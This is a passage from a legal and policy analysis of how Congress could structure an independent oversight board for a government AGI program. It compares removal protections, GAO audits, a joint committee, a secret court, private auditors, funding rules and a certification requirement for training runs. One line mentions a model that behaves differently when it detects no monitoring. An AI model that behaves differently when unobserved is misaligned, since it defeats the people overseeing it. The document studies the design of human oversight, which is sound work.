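The PCLOB and the DNFSB follow this model, and most of what can go wrong with it has already happened to one of them. The president appoints the members, and the agency under review controls the clearances and the files. The president can make the board ineffective by leaving seats empty, letting officials withhold records, or ignoring what it publishes.

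Congress could write an explicit limit on removal into the statute creating an AGI board, which would give its members an advantage over the PCLOB's. The dismissed members in *LeBlanc* have to argue that Congress limited removal without writing a clause that says so. If Congress wrote the clause, the courts would have to decide only whether the Constitution allows it. The members would have a fair argument that it does, because *Slaughter* did not settle the status of bodies that hold no executive power.

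### The trade-off between power and protection

Congress therefore faces a tradeoff under *Slaughter*, because the more a board can block, the more clearly it exercises executive power and the weaker the case for protecting its members from dismissal.

The case for the board's independence depends on its powers. It is strongest if the board only reads files and publishes reports. Subpoena power weakens it, but congressional committees issue subpoenas too, so a board that used them only to inform Congress would still have an argument. If members could vote to delay the program, even for a month, they would have very little argument left.

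Giving up the power to block is also a worse trade than it first appears, because Congress would exchange a definite power for an argument for protecting members from removal that the Supreme Court has not accepted. If the president wants to deploy a model that the board considers unsafe and the board can block him, he has to dismiss members by name and find replacements whom the Senate will confirm. If the board can only report, he can deploy the model the same day he reads the report, even if the members' jobs are protected.

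Protection from dismissal matters more than a veto when nobody outside the program knows that anything is wrong. A member who fears being fired may decide not to ask why a model behaves differently when it detects no monitoring, and a veto is no use to a member who never learns of the problem. If officials are most likely to hide problems, Congress should want investigators who are protected from dismissal. If officials are most likely to know about problems and carry on anyway, it should want a veto, even if the president can fire the members who hold it.

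### Could the Federal Reserve exception cover an AGI board?

The Federal Reserve writes rules for banks, yet the president may dismiss its governors only for cause. If an AGI board could sit within it, the board would not have to choose between the power to make rules and protection from dismissal.

The argument for extending the exception starts with the Court's concern in *Cook* that even the suspicion of political manipulation of monetary policy could do great harm. Control over an AGI system seems at least as tempting to a president as control over interest rates. The Court also accepted that a modern institution can continue an old idea in a new form, since the Federal Reserve is not a copy of the First Bank of the United States. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that the justices left open how much executive power the Federal Reserve may hold while its governors keep their protection,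 so an agency can evidently have some of both. Before either decision, Dorf on Law's *Towards a Functional Theory of Independent Agencies* (2025) suggested that a functioning Congress might respond to the exception by rewriting the laws behind other independent agencies.

The argument against applying the rule in *Cook* to an AGI board is mostly historical. An analysis on Just Security calls the rule a "Historical Practice Exception," and an AGI board has no such practice behind it. The First Congress created a bank that the president did not control, but no independent inspector of weapons or secret government work. The dissenters in *Slaughter* offered three early commissions as examples of independence, but the majority rejected all three.

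An AGI program would also involve the military and foreign affairs, where courts defer most to presidents. The government would challenge an AGI board's protection from removal, although it did not challenge the Federal Reserve's in *Cook*.

The votes also suggest that the exception is small. Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined both majorities, and both treated the Federal Reserve as a special case. Justice Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The easiest way to reduce that tension is to keep the exception small.

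Congress could imitate the old bank, whose directors answered to private stockholders, by chartering a part-private corporation to run or supervise the AGI program. Just Security notes that Roberts has dropped the word "quasi-private," which the Court had earlier used for the Federal Reserve, so making the corporation part-private may not help much. The arrangement would also give a dangerous technology to people who answered to neither voters nor the president. The Federal Reserve exception probably does not cover such a corporation, and Congress would be unwise to design a board that depends on it.

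### An audit office under Congress

A body that belongs to Congress avoids *Slaughter* because it does not work for the president. The main example is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. When the post becomes vacant, a bipartisan commission of members of Congress suggests candidates, and the president nominates one for the Senate to confirm.

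Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution for one of several reasons listed in law, such as inefficiency, neglect of duty or a serious crime. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General.

*Bowsher* limits the powers Congress can give an office with this security. A 1985 law to shrink the deficit told the Comptroller General to report how much each program should lose and required the president to order those cuts. The Supreme Court held that Congress may not give the execution of a law to an official it can remove by any means other than impeachment, because Congress would then control the execution itself. An AGI auditor inside GAO could therefore tell Congress that a training run was unsafe, but Congress could not give the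 auditor power to stop it.

GAO can demand records from agencies and sue if they refuse, but it rarely sues. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its best-known suit, for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, because the Comptroller General had suffered no injury that a court could remedy. In 2017 Congress confirmed GAO's right to sue but kept an exception for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A president could apply that label to much of a secret AGI program, and GAO could then not sue for those records.

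GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro's term ended on December 29, 2025, amid what Roll Call's *GAO chief's pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) called a clash with the White House. Orice Williams Brown, GAO's chief operating officer, became acting head the next day. She has all the powers of the post until the Senate confirms a successor, according to GAO's *Acting Comptroller General of the United States*. GAO (2026) still listed her as acting in its June organization chart.

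This vacancy has done much less damage than the empty seats at the two boards, because the outgoing Comptroller General chooses the acting replacement. CREW's *One of the last remaining checks on presidential power is leaving office*, from a group that campaigns for ethics in government, says nobody else may make that choice. So the president could not install a loyal official for the interim, though he could at an inspector general's office.

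GAO may have an acting head for a long time. In each of the last two vacancies, the acting head served for at least two years before a new Comptroller General took office, according to CREW's *The changing of GAO's guard*. In January 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* urged Republican senators to fill the post before the November election, while they were sure of their majority. If the post is still open in January 2027, the new Senate will decide on any nominee. Either party could leave the post empty for years, and an acting head without a 15-year term may be more careful about whom she offends.

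Courts may also have to decide which bodies belong to Congress. President Trump tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, whose office is part of the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court has let her stay while she sues, without ruling on the merits. If she loses, Congress could not assume that placing an AGI watchdog in the legislative branch would protect it, particularly if the watchdog had powers over anyone outside Congress.

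### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress faced a similar problem in 1945, when it had to decide who would control atomic energy, a secret technology that few of its members understood. The War Department drafted a bill for a powerful commission whose members the president could hardly remove. President Truman backed it at first, then privately withdrew his support, partly because of the limits on removal. The law he signed in August 1946 created an Atomic Energy Commission whose members he could dismiss, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it.

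The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five from either party in each group. Congressional leaders chose the members, so no president could remove them. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes it as perhaps the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. It handled every bill on atomic energy, military or civilian, and usually sent both houses the same text. When the houses disagreed, its members served on the committee that settled the difference. It employed about 20 staff when most committees were limited to four professionals and six clerks.

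The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy drew its power from information that other committees could not see. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed," and in 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. Senator Stuart Symington sat on the Armed Services Committee for years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

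The members could take part in decisions because they learned of them before officials made them. From 1951 the commission had to put any plan to share atomic secrets with another country before the committee for 30 days, and Congress later extended this requirement to other decisions. The senators on the committee also held the hearings on nominees. John McCone became the commission's chairman only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run it, and he later opposed the president's budget policy on the committee's behalf. His predecessor, Lewis Strauss, had withheld some information from the committee to keep his advice to President Eisenhower confidential, fought the committee for years, and turned down a second term.

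The committee was far more independent of the president than of the program. Its members wanted more nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and they often pushed a cautious commission to go faster. Symington was shocked at how closely the committee worked with the commission and the Pentagon, and at the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear program. By the early 1970s, critics questioned whether people who promoted reactors could also judge their safety. Congress split up the commission in 1974 for that reason, and other committees began taking over parts of the Joint Committee's work. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster" for the industry. Congress abolished it in 1977 and gave its jurisdiction to the ordinary committees of each house, according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 2258*.

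An AGI committee could lose its independence in the same way. Its members would probably volunteer because they found the technology exciting or wanted contracts for their states. They would hear mostly from the people building it, and colleagues outside the committee would defer to the members because they couldn't see the files themselves. Reserving some seats for skeptics would help, but nobody has found a reliable way to define a skeptic.

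A new committee would also lack one of the old committee's strongest powers, the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel an executive decision by a vote without passing a law. The Supreme Court ended it in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, stay in the United States, and the House of Representatives voted to cancel that decision. The Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. A committee of 18 members therefore could not cancel a training run by a vote.

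But the Court did not object to laws that make officials report a decision and wait before carrying it out. Congress could require an AGI program to hand over its safety tests and wait 30 days before starting a large run or deploying a model. The overseers would not vote on the decision, so the wait would not give them executive power, and the same rule could work for a reporting board in the executive branch. This is the best way around the trade-off, though the wait only helps if the overseers can persuade someone during it. A committee would also have influence over the budget. Congress could refuse to fund the next phase, although both houses would have to agree.

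It is less certain that a new committee could get the information. The two intelligence committees have had the right to be "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s but have never matched the Joint Committee's influence. The Congressional Research Service attributes the difference largely to personalities and to presidents who did not resist the Joint Committee. In Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004), a senior Republican Senate aide said that nobody wanted to serve on joint committees and that even the atomic one had not been very effective. The aide is probably wrong about the Joint Committee, given what it did to Strauss and McCone, but may well be right about how senators would see a new one. The Joint Committee also never had to work while different parties controlled the House and Senate, when it could have split 9–9.

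Part of the old duty survives, because the Secretary of Energy must still keep the relevant committees fully informed about his department's activities, according to Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2259*. Read literally, that requirement covers the Genesis Mission. The department could argue that the provision covers only atomic energy because it is part of the atomic energy laws, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence about AI.

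### Judges

Courts avoid the trade-off most clearly, because federal judges can block the government and the president cannot dismiss them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, decides in secret whether the government may wiretap suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. The Chief Justice picks its 11 judges from the regular federal courts for terms of up to seven years. They read classified applications, and if they refuse an order, the government cannot lawfully carry out surveillance that requires one.

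For decades, judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually heard only the government's side. Starting in 2006, they approved the phone-records program that an appeals court later found unlawful. The PCLOB recommended in 2014 that outside lawyers argue against the government in important cases, and Congress created a panel of outside advisers in 2015. The court must normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. The advisers need clearances from the executive branch, and they cannot appeal a ruling for the government.

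A similar court could decide some questions about an AGI program, such as whether officials may run a model on Americans' private messages, because a judge can compare such a request with a legal standard. Judges are much less suited to deciding whether a training run is safe. They have no laboratory for testing models, and the Constitution limits them to deciding legal disputes, so a general power to approve research might be struck down.

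Judges also depend on what officials tell them. In 2011 one of the surveillance court's judges complained that the government had, for the third time in less than three years, disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection program. Officials can also bypass the court entirely. After September 2001, President Bush had the National Security Agency intercept some international calls without the court's orders. Most of the court's judges learned of this from the press four years later, and one of them resigned.

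Congress could instead let judges appoint an inspector for the program, as they once appointed independent counsels. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* leaves open whether the president could dismiss a court-appointed official, so the inspector might be no harder to remove than an ordinary board member.

### An auditor outside government

A private auditor holds no government office from which the president could remove it. The accord six AI companies signed in September relies on private auditors, and a federal agency could hire one to test its own models. The auditor's independence would then depend on who paid it and who granted its security clearances.

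If the program paid the auditor, the auditor would be working for the officials it was judging. The government can normally end a federal contract whenever it wants, so the program could dismiss the auditor at will. Congress could instead pay the auditor through GAO. The program could not cancel that contract, but it would still control the building, the computers and the models.

Congress cannot solve the clearance problem so easily. Members of Congress and federal judges can see classified information because of their office, but everyone else needs the executive branch's permission, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have been very reluctant to review a refusal. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The order also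 suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where he then worked. An auditing firm that depends on classified contracts would consider the risk of similar treatment before publishing a harsh report.

Congress could give a private body legal powers, but the courts might then treat it as part of the government. In 2002 Congress set up a nonprofit board to oversee the auditors of public companies and declared that it was not a government agency. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government and struck down its members' extra layer of protection from dismissal.

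### The placements compared

The table gives Congress two rows, because an audit office and a joint committee would work very differently.

| Placement | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | What it can compel | What secrets it may see | How to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive board that can block | President, with Senate consent | President, at will | A halt to the program | Whatever its statute allows, if the executive branch grants clearances | Replace members who vote no |
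| Executive board that only reports | President, with Senate consent | President, unless courts uphold an explicit removal clause | Answers, and perhaps records | The same on paper, but officials can stall | Leave seats empty, withhold records, ignore reports |
| Audit office under Congress | President, with Senate consent, after Congress suggests names | Congress, by impeachment or joint resolution | Agency records, by lawsuit if necessary | Little that the president designates as intelligence | Label the program intelligence; leave the post vacant |
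| Joint committee of Congress | Leaders of each house | Each house; voters | Witnesses and records; with both houses, a cut in funds | Potentially everything, without clearances | Resist its requests, or win its members over to the program |
| Special court | Chief Justice | Congress, by impeachment | A halt to any use that needs its order | Whatever the government files | Give it incomplete facts, or never apply |
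| Outside auditor | Whoever signs the contract | Whoever signs the contract | Only what the contract promises | Only what the executive branch clears it to see | End the contract or revoke the clearances |

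## Which rules would keep an AGI oversight board working?

Federal law already has a partial remedy for each way of disabling an oversight board, though no agency has all of them. Congress could combine them in one statute for an AGI board. The combined remedies would slow a hostile president, but he could still ignore the weakened board and continue the program. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the program's next step depend on a working board.

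### Dismissal

If the board can only report, Congress should write explicit limits on removing its members into the law and defend them in court. If the board can block the program, courts will probably strike those limits down, and the president would then control the veto. Congress could prepare for that with a *nonseverability clause*, which sets out what else lapses if a court strikes down one part of a law. In a 2020 case about robocalls, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts should follow such clauses. Under one, if a court let the president dismiss members at will, the program could lose its authority to start new training runs until Congress voted again. A president who wanted the program would then have a reason not to challenge the limits on removal. But legislators who also want the program may not want to risk losing it in a lawsuit.

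Supermajority voting is easier to defend because it leaves the president free to dismiss anyone. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. The Federal Election Commission has six seats, with at most three for either party, and it needs four votes for most important decisions. A president who dismissed every commissioner from the other party would still lack the votes to act. The commission often deadlocks, and then nothing happens to the politician under investigation. On an AGI board, a deadlock would stop the program if it needed four votes to proceed, but would let it through if the board needed four votes to object.

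The vote threshold also has to be high enough that the president's party can't reach it alone. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which runs union elections and judges complaints against employers and unions, has five seats and by tradition overturns its own precedents only with three votes. The president's party gained a 2–1 majority there in January 2026. National Law Review (2026) reported that the board indicated it would wait for a third vote, while its two Republicans used footnotes in their decisions to list precedents to revisit. The Senate confirmed a third Republican in August, according to Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026). Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* describes the new majority's first reversal, in September, which changed the rules on disciplining workers for outbursts. The tradition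 delayed that reversal by about eight months, so a five-seat AGI board would need a four-vote rule.

### Vacancy

The simplest rule against vacancy lets every member stay until a successor takes office. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's statute once had that rule, as an older edition published by the board shows. Congress later limited it to members the board needs for its quorum. The Federal Election Commission still has the rule. Ellen Weintraub, a Democratic commissioner, stayed for almost 18 years after her term expired in 2007, until President Trump dismissed her in 2025.

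Her case also shows how a president can get around the rule. A federal appeals court held in 1996 that even if a statute protected members of a credit union regulator during their terms, the protection ended when the terms did. The rule also doesn't cover seats left empty by dismissal, resignation or death, and it lets a president keep a friendly member indefinitely without another Senate confirmation.

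Congress could also have a say in who fills the seats. For the board that manages federal employees' retirement savings, the president must consider names from the Speaker of the House for one seat and from the Senate majority leader for another. A commission similarly suggests candidates for Comptroller General. For an AGI board, each party's leaders could propose names for their own party's seats. This would make it harder for a president to satisfy the party limit with someone who belongs to the other party in name only.

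The names on the list can only be suggestions. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court struck down the original design of the Federal Election Commission because congressional leaders appointed most of its voting members. So the president can ignore the list or nominate nobody, but he may not always want to. Mondaq (2026) reports that the White House renominated David Prouty, the only Democrat on the National Labor Relations Board, in April 2026.

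The third defense is a standing delegation that survives the loss of a quorum. The NLRB lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox and left the board with two members. Its regional directors, career officials to whom the board had long ago delegated the running of union elections, kept working. Satellite Healthcare, a California employer, argued that the regional director in its case could not rule on its objections to an election or certify the result while the board had no quorum.

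In the National Labor Relations Board's *Satellite Healthcare (Santa Rosa)* (2026), two Republican members and one Democrat held that regional directors can use their delegated powers whether or not the board has a quorum. The labor statute expressly allows the delegation, and a federal appeals court had accepted the same reading of it in 2015. The company objected that the 2015 ruling relied on *Chevron*, the doctrine of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, which the Supreme Court had since abandoned. The members replied that the Supreme Court had expressly left in place earlier rulings that relied on the doctrine. The decision was the board's first published one after it regained its quorum, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Affirms Regional Directors' Power When Board Lacks Quorum* (2026), and the National Labor Relations Board (2026) applied it again in June.

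If a board loses its quorum, powers it has delegated to staff are safer than powers it has delegated to its remaining members. From 2008 to 2010 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) had only two members, who decided almost 600 cases using powers that the full board had given to a three-member panel. The Supreme Court ruled in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010) that two members could not use those powers, but added that it was not casting doubt on the powers delegated to regional directors, who are staff.

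Even a secure delegation of power to staff leaves gaps when a board lacks a quorum. Taft's *Agency Update*, a law firm's summary, explains that without a quorum, staff could still investigate unfair labor practices and prosecute them before the agency's judges, but nobody could decide the appeals. An AGI board's staff could similarly be able to collect evidence but not act on it. The statute should at least let a staff director open reviews, demand records and send findings to Congress. It should also bar a board without a quorum from restricting that work, which the PCLOB's lone member can do.

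A president who disliked the reviews might try to dismiss the staff director. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* leaves open whether a president can directly remove an official whom an agency's leaders appointed.

### Money

OMB withheld money from the inspectors general's council by refusing to apportion it, which is one reason to fund an AGI board outside yearly appropriations. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress can do this, rejecting a claim by payday lenders' trade groups that the bureau's funding was invalid. The bureau's director decides how much it reasonably needs, up to a cap that rises with inflation, and the Federal Reserve transfers the money.

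The trade groups argued that both chambers of Congress must periodically approve an agency's funding, so that either can block it by doing nothing. The Supreme Court disagreed, 7–2. Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to be a law that authorizes spending from a specified source for designated purposes. The First Congress had let the Customs Service and the Post Office pay their costs out of the money they collected, with no time limit. The Constitution sets a two-year limit only on money to support an army, so a civilian board could have permanent funding even if the program it oversees belongs to the military.

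The CFPB's statute also exempts its money from apportionment, so OMB cannot withhold it as it withheld the council's. In November 2025 the administration found another way, when the Justice Department concluded that the "combined earnings" that fund the bureau meant the Federal Reserve's profits. The Federal Reserve's interest costs had recently exceeded its income, so on that reading the bureau had nothing to draw on. Government lawyers told a court that the bureau expected to use up its balances in early 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal District Court Clarifies CFPB Injunction, Rejects OLC Funding Theory* (2025).

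Three judges rejected this reading. *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that by the time the third judge ruled, in September 2026, the acting director had already asked for money under protest because courts had ordered him to. She found that he had a duty to ask, but she issued no order about that year's money because the fiscal year ended in five days.

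An AGI board's statute could avoid this dispute by naming a fixed sum, adjusted for inflation, that the Treasury must transfer every October 1 without a request. The Treasury could still refuse, but it would have no ambiguous phrase to rely on. Congress would also need to protect the staff, because separate funding did not stop the administration from trying to lay off most of the CFPB's employees. The law that forbids Homeland Security to substantially reduce FEMA's functions is a useful model, but requiring a minimum number of technical staff would be clearer.

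Permanent funding has a drawback, because Congress may want to cut a board whose members feud or stop working, as the DNFSB's once did. The Regulatory Review's *Why the Court's CFPB Decision Is Correct and Important* (2024) supports the decision but favors time limits on agency funding in general. Funding for ten years at a time would outlast any president and still force Congress to review the board again.

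### Refused access

GAO has the best existing procedure for challenging an agency's refusal to share a record. The Comptroller General can send a written request to the agency's head, who has 20 days to describe the record and explain the refusal. If GAO still cannot see it, the Comptroller General may report this to the president and Congress, and may sue 20 days later. When an agency denies an inspector general timely access to records, recent spending laws require the inspector general to tell the appropriations committees within five days.

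An agency can most easily evade such a rule by never formally refusing a request. For months, the Energy Department told the DNFSB that it had not formally denied anything, while several requests went unanswered. An AGI board's statute should therefore count silence as a refusal. For example, if the records have not arrived after ten days, the staff director would have to notify named committees within the next five. Notification should be mandatory. GAO's law only permits the Comptroller General to report, and an acting head who wants to keep the job may prefer not to.

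Officials could also send thousands of irrelevant files, or claim that a system is outside the board's jurisdiction. Standing access would help more than a shorter deadline. If the board's engineers had their own accounts on the program's computers, with permission to read the logs and run tests, officials could block them only by deliberately cutting off their access, and the engineers would know the same day. The program could reasonably insist on strict security for those accounts, but not on deciding what the engineers look at.

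### Blocked publication

White House officials made more than 200 revisions to the PCLOB's first report to Congress. A law exempts several financial regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, from this kind of *clearance*, meaning prior approval of a text by the White House or another agency. They may send Congress testimony and advice on legislation without approval, as long as they note that the views are not necessarily the president's.

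A similar rule for the Department of Homeland Security did not work as written. The 2007 act that made the PCLOB independent also required the department's privacy officer to report directly to Congress, without prior comment or amendment by the department or OMB. In January 2008 the Justice Department concluded that Congress could not constitutionally stop the president and his aides from reviewing the reports first. The Justice Department would probably make the same argument about an AGI board in the executive branch. The argument would be weaker if the board only investigated and a court found that it held no executive power.

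Congress can reduce the board's reliance on individual courage. The statute could require the staff director to send every finished report, with any dissenting members' views attached, to the committees and the president at the same time on a fixed date. Officials could comment freely, but only after the report was sent.

Classification is harder to overcome because the executive branch decides what is secret, but Congress has its own way to publish classified information. Under a 1976 resolution, the Senate Intelligence Committee may vote to disclose it, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides. The House has a similar rule, which its intelligence committee used in early 2018 to release a Republican memo that criticized FBI surveillance. President Trump allowed the release, but days later he sent the Democrats' reply back for redactions. A majority will rarely force a president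 of its own party to accept an embarrassing disclosure, so these rules would help an AGI board mainly when the party opposing the president controls a chamber.

### The reversed default

These rules are all meant to keep the board working while the program continues. Congress could instead make the program depend on the board, by releasing the program's money or allowing its next major step only after a board with a quorum certifies that stated safety conditions have been met. Vacancies that left the board without a quorum would then delay the program rather than let it continue without oversight.

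Congress did something close to this with the DNFSB in 2008. The board doubted that one building in a new plutonium research complex planned by Los Alamos National Laboratory could withstand an earthquake and keep its safety systems, including ventilation, working. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2009 capped the project's money for that year at $50.2 million until 15 days after the board and NNSA, which runs the weapons sites, had each certified that the board's concerns were resolved.

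According to the letter that the National Nuclear Security Administration (2009) sent to Congress, the board then set out its concerns as formal findings in five letters. NNSA responded to each finding, and the board wrote back to close it. NNSA also had a team of experts from outside the project review the design. The board issued its certification on September 4, in the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Chemistry and Metallurgy Research Replacement Facility Project* (2009), and NNSA issued its own on September 14. The 15 days ended on September 29, one day before the end of the fiscal year.

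The cover letter of the board's report lists four members and no chairman, so the board had one member more than a quorum. If two of them had left that summer, the project could not have spent more than the cap unless Congress changed the law. The certification didn't end the board's oversight. In a later report, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2009) noted that it might raise new concerns as the design developed.

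The Los Alamos case is only a partial precedent. It concerned one building for one year, and NNSA had no strategic rival racing it to finish. Congress also intervened after the board had identified specific problems, whereas an AGI board would have to certify systems whose problems may not have been found yet. Giving an outside board a say was unusual, but withholding money until an official certifies something is ordinary. Voteview's *110th Congress > House > Vote 1537* summarizes a 2008 defense bill that held back 80 percent of a year's money for an Army helicopter until 30 days after a Pentagon official reported that it had passed a test.

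A limit on spending also has a practical advantage over an order to stop, because federal law makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has not made available. Prosecutors have almost never used that law, but budget officers take it seriously, and many would refuse to approve a payment that violated the limit.

For an AGI program, the rule would have to cover more than money, because companies might donate computing power, as they have to the Genesis Mission. It could require a certificate before the program starts a training run above a stated size, connects a model to military systems, or deploys it. The board's staff must not be able to issue the certificate under a standing delegation. Otherwise, a president could empty the board and pressure the staff director to issue it.

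### A worked example

Imagine a five-seat board with a quorum of three and at most three members from one party. One seat is vacant on January 1, and the other four are split evenly between the parties. The program plans a large training run for June 1 and wants to deploy the model on October 1. The president dismisses both members from the other party for questioning the safety tests. That leaves two members, one of whom has a term ending on April 1.

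The timing of appointments is based on the NLRB's experience. According to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Board Plucks 'Low-Hanging Fruit' Since Quorum Restored*, President Trump took six months to name nominees, and the board regained its quorum about six months later. The column for today's rules combines the DNFSB's holdover rule with the PCLOB's limits on staff. Under the reversed default, members can stay on unconditionally after their terms expire, the staff director can open reviews, and a certificate takes three votes.

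| Date | Today's rules | Reversed default |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Two members remain. Staff finish old reviews but cannot open new ones. | Two members remain. Staff review the plan for the June run. |
| February 1 | The president nominates nobody. | The president nominates one member, because he wants the June run. |
| April 1 | One member's term ends and she must leave. One remains. | Her term ends and she stays. |
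| June 1 | The training run starts without a review. | The run cannot start. |
| July 1 | The president nominates two members. | The Senate is still considering the nominee. |
| August 1 | The board still has one member. | The new member takes office and restores the quorum. |
| September 1 | Training continues. | All three members certify the run, and it starts three months late. |
| October 1 | The program deploys the model. | Training continues. |
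| January 1 | Two new members restore the quorum, three months after deployment. | Training ends, and the model needs a second certificate before deployment. |

Under today's rules, the dismissals had no consequences for the president that year. Under the reversed default, they would have delayed him by three months. If he had waited until July to nominate the new member, that member would have arrived the following January and the run would have started in February, eight months late.

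The example also shows a flaw, because the president loses time but ends up with a friendlier board. The two remaining members belong to his party, and the party limit lets him add a third. On September 1 those three members approve the run, and nobody who questioned the tests has a vote.

A four-vote rule would change that. The president would need two more members, and at least one would have to come from the other party, ideally from a list proposed by its leaders. If he nominated both on February 1 and they took office on August 1, all four members would have to agree. If the member from the other party refused on September 1 and he dismissed her that day, the run could not start before March, nine months late, because each replacement would take about six months.

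### How the reversed default could fail

Because the board could block the program by withholding a certificate, the president could probably remove its members at will. That matters less than on an ordinary board, because firing members wouldn't produce a certificate. The harder constitutional question is whether Congress may bar the president from running a program until the Senate confirms someone to the board. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate could prevent a quorum by withholding its consent. The president's lawyers would argue that the rule gives the Senate control over carrying out the law and, if the program belongs to the Defense Department, interferes with his command of the military. Congress has a good answer, because it need not fund an AGI program at all. No court seems to have ruled on a condition this broad. The argument about military command would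 be stronger if the rule shut down a model already in use.

The rule is more likely to fail through a waiver. Presidents usually ask for one in laws that restrict national security spending. In 1995 Congress held back half of the State Department's money for overseas buildings until the United States opened an embassy in Jerusalem, but let the president waive the limit for six months at a time on national security grounds. Presidents Clinton, Bush, Obama and Trump used the waiver for almost two decades. An AGI board's waiver could last 30 days, require the president's own signature and a written explanation to Congress, and be available only once per training run. Congress would probably find it easier to refuse a waiver before the program exists than after officials have spent billions on it.

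The president could also find appointees who approve everything. A four-vote rule and party lists make that harder, but the other party's leaders may want to win the AGI race as much as the president does, and then probably nobody on the board would say no. Officials could also redefine the work to avoid review. If the rule covers training runs above a certain size, they could train a slightly smaller model and improve it afterwards, so the board's staff should be able to decide what counts as a new run.

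The best argument against the reversed default is that it could cause long delays. The Senate took 17 months to confirm Patricia Lee to the DNFSB. At that speed, a member nominated on February 1 would take office in July of the next year, and a run planned for the first June would start more than a year late. The halt would happen even if the model was harmless, and a rival state could take the lead in the meantime. A Senate controlled by the party opposing the president could also stop the program by refusing to vote on any nominee.

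Congress could limit this danger by making the halt depend on who caused the vacancy. If the president has nominated qualified people from the lists and the Senate has not voted within 120 days, the program could proceed after sending its safety tests to Congress and waiting 30 days. The Senate could then delay a run for only five months. The halt would still apply in full if the president had dismissed the members. A president who thinks a rival is close behind can avoid most of the delay by not dismissing them.
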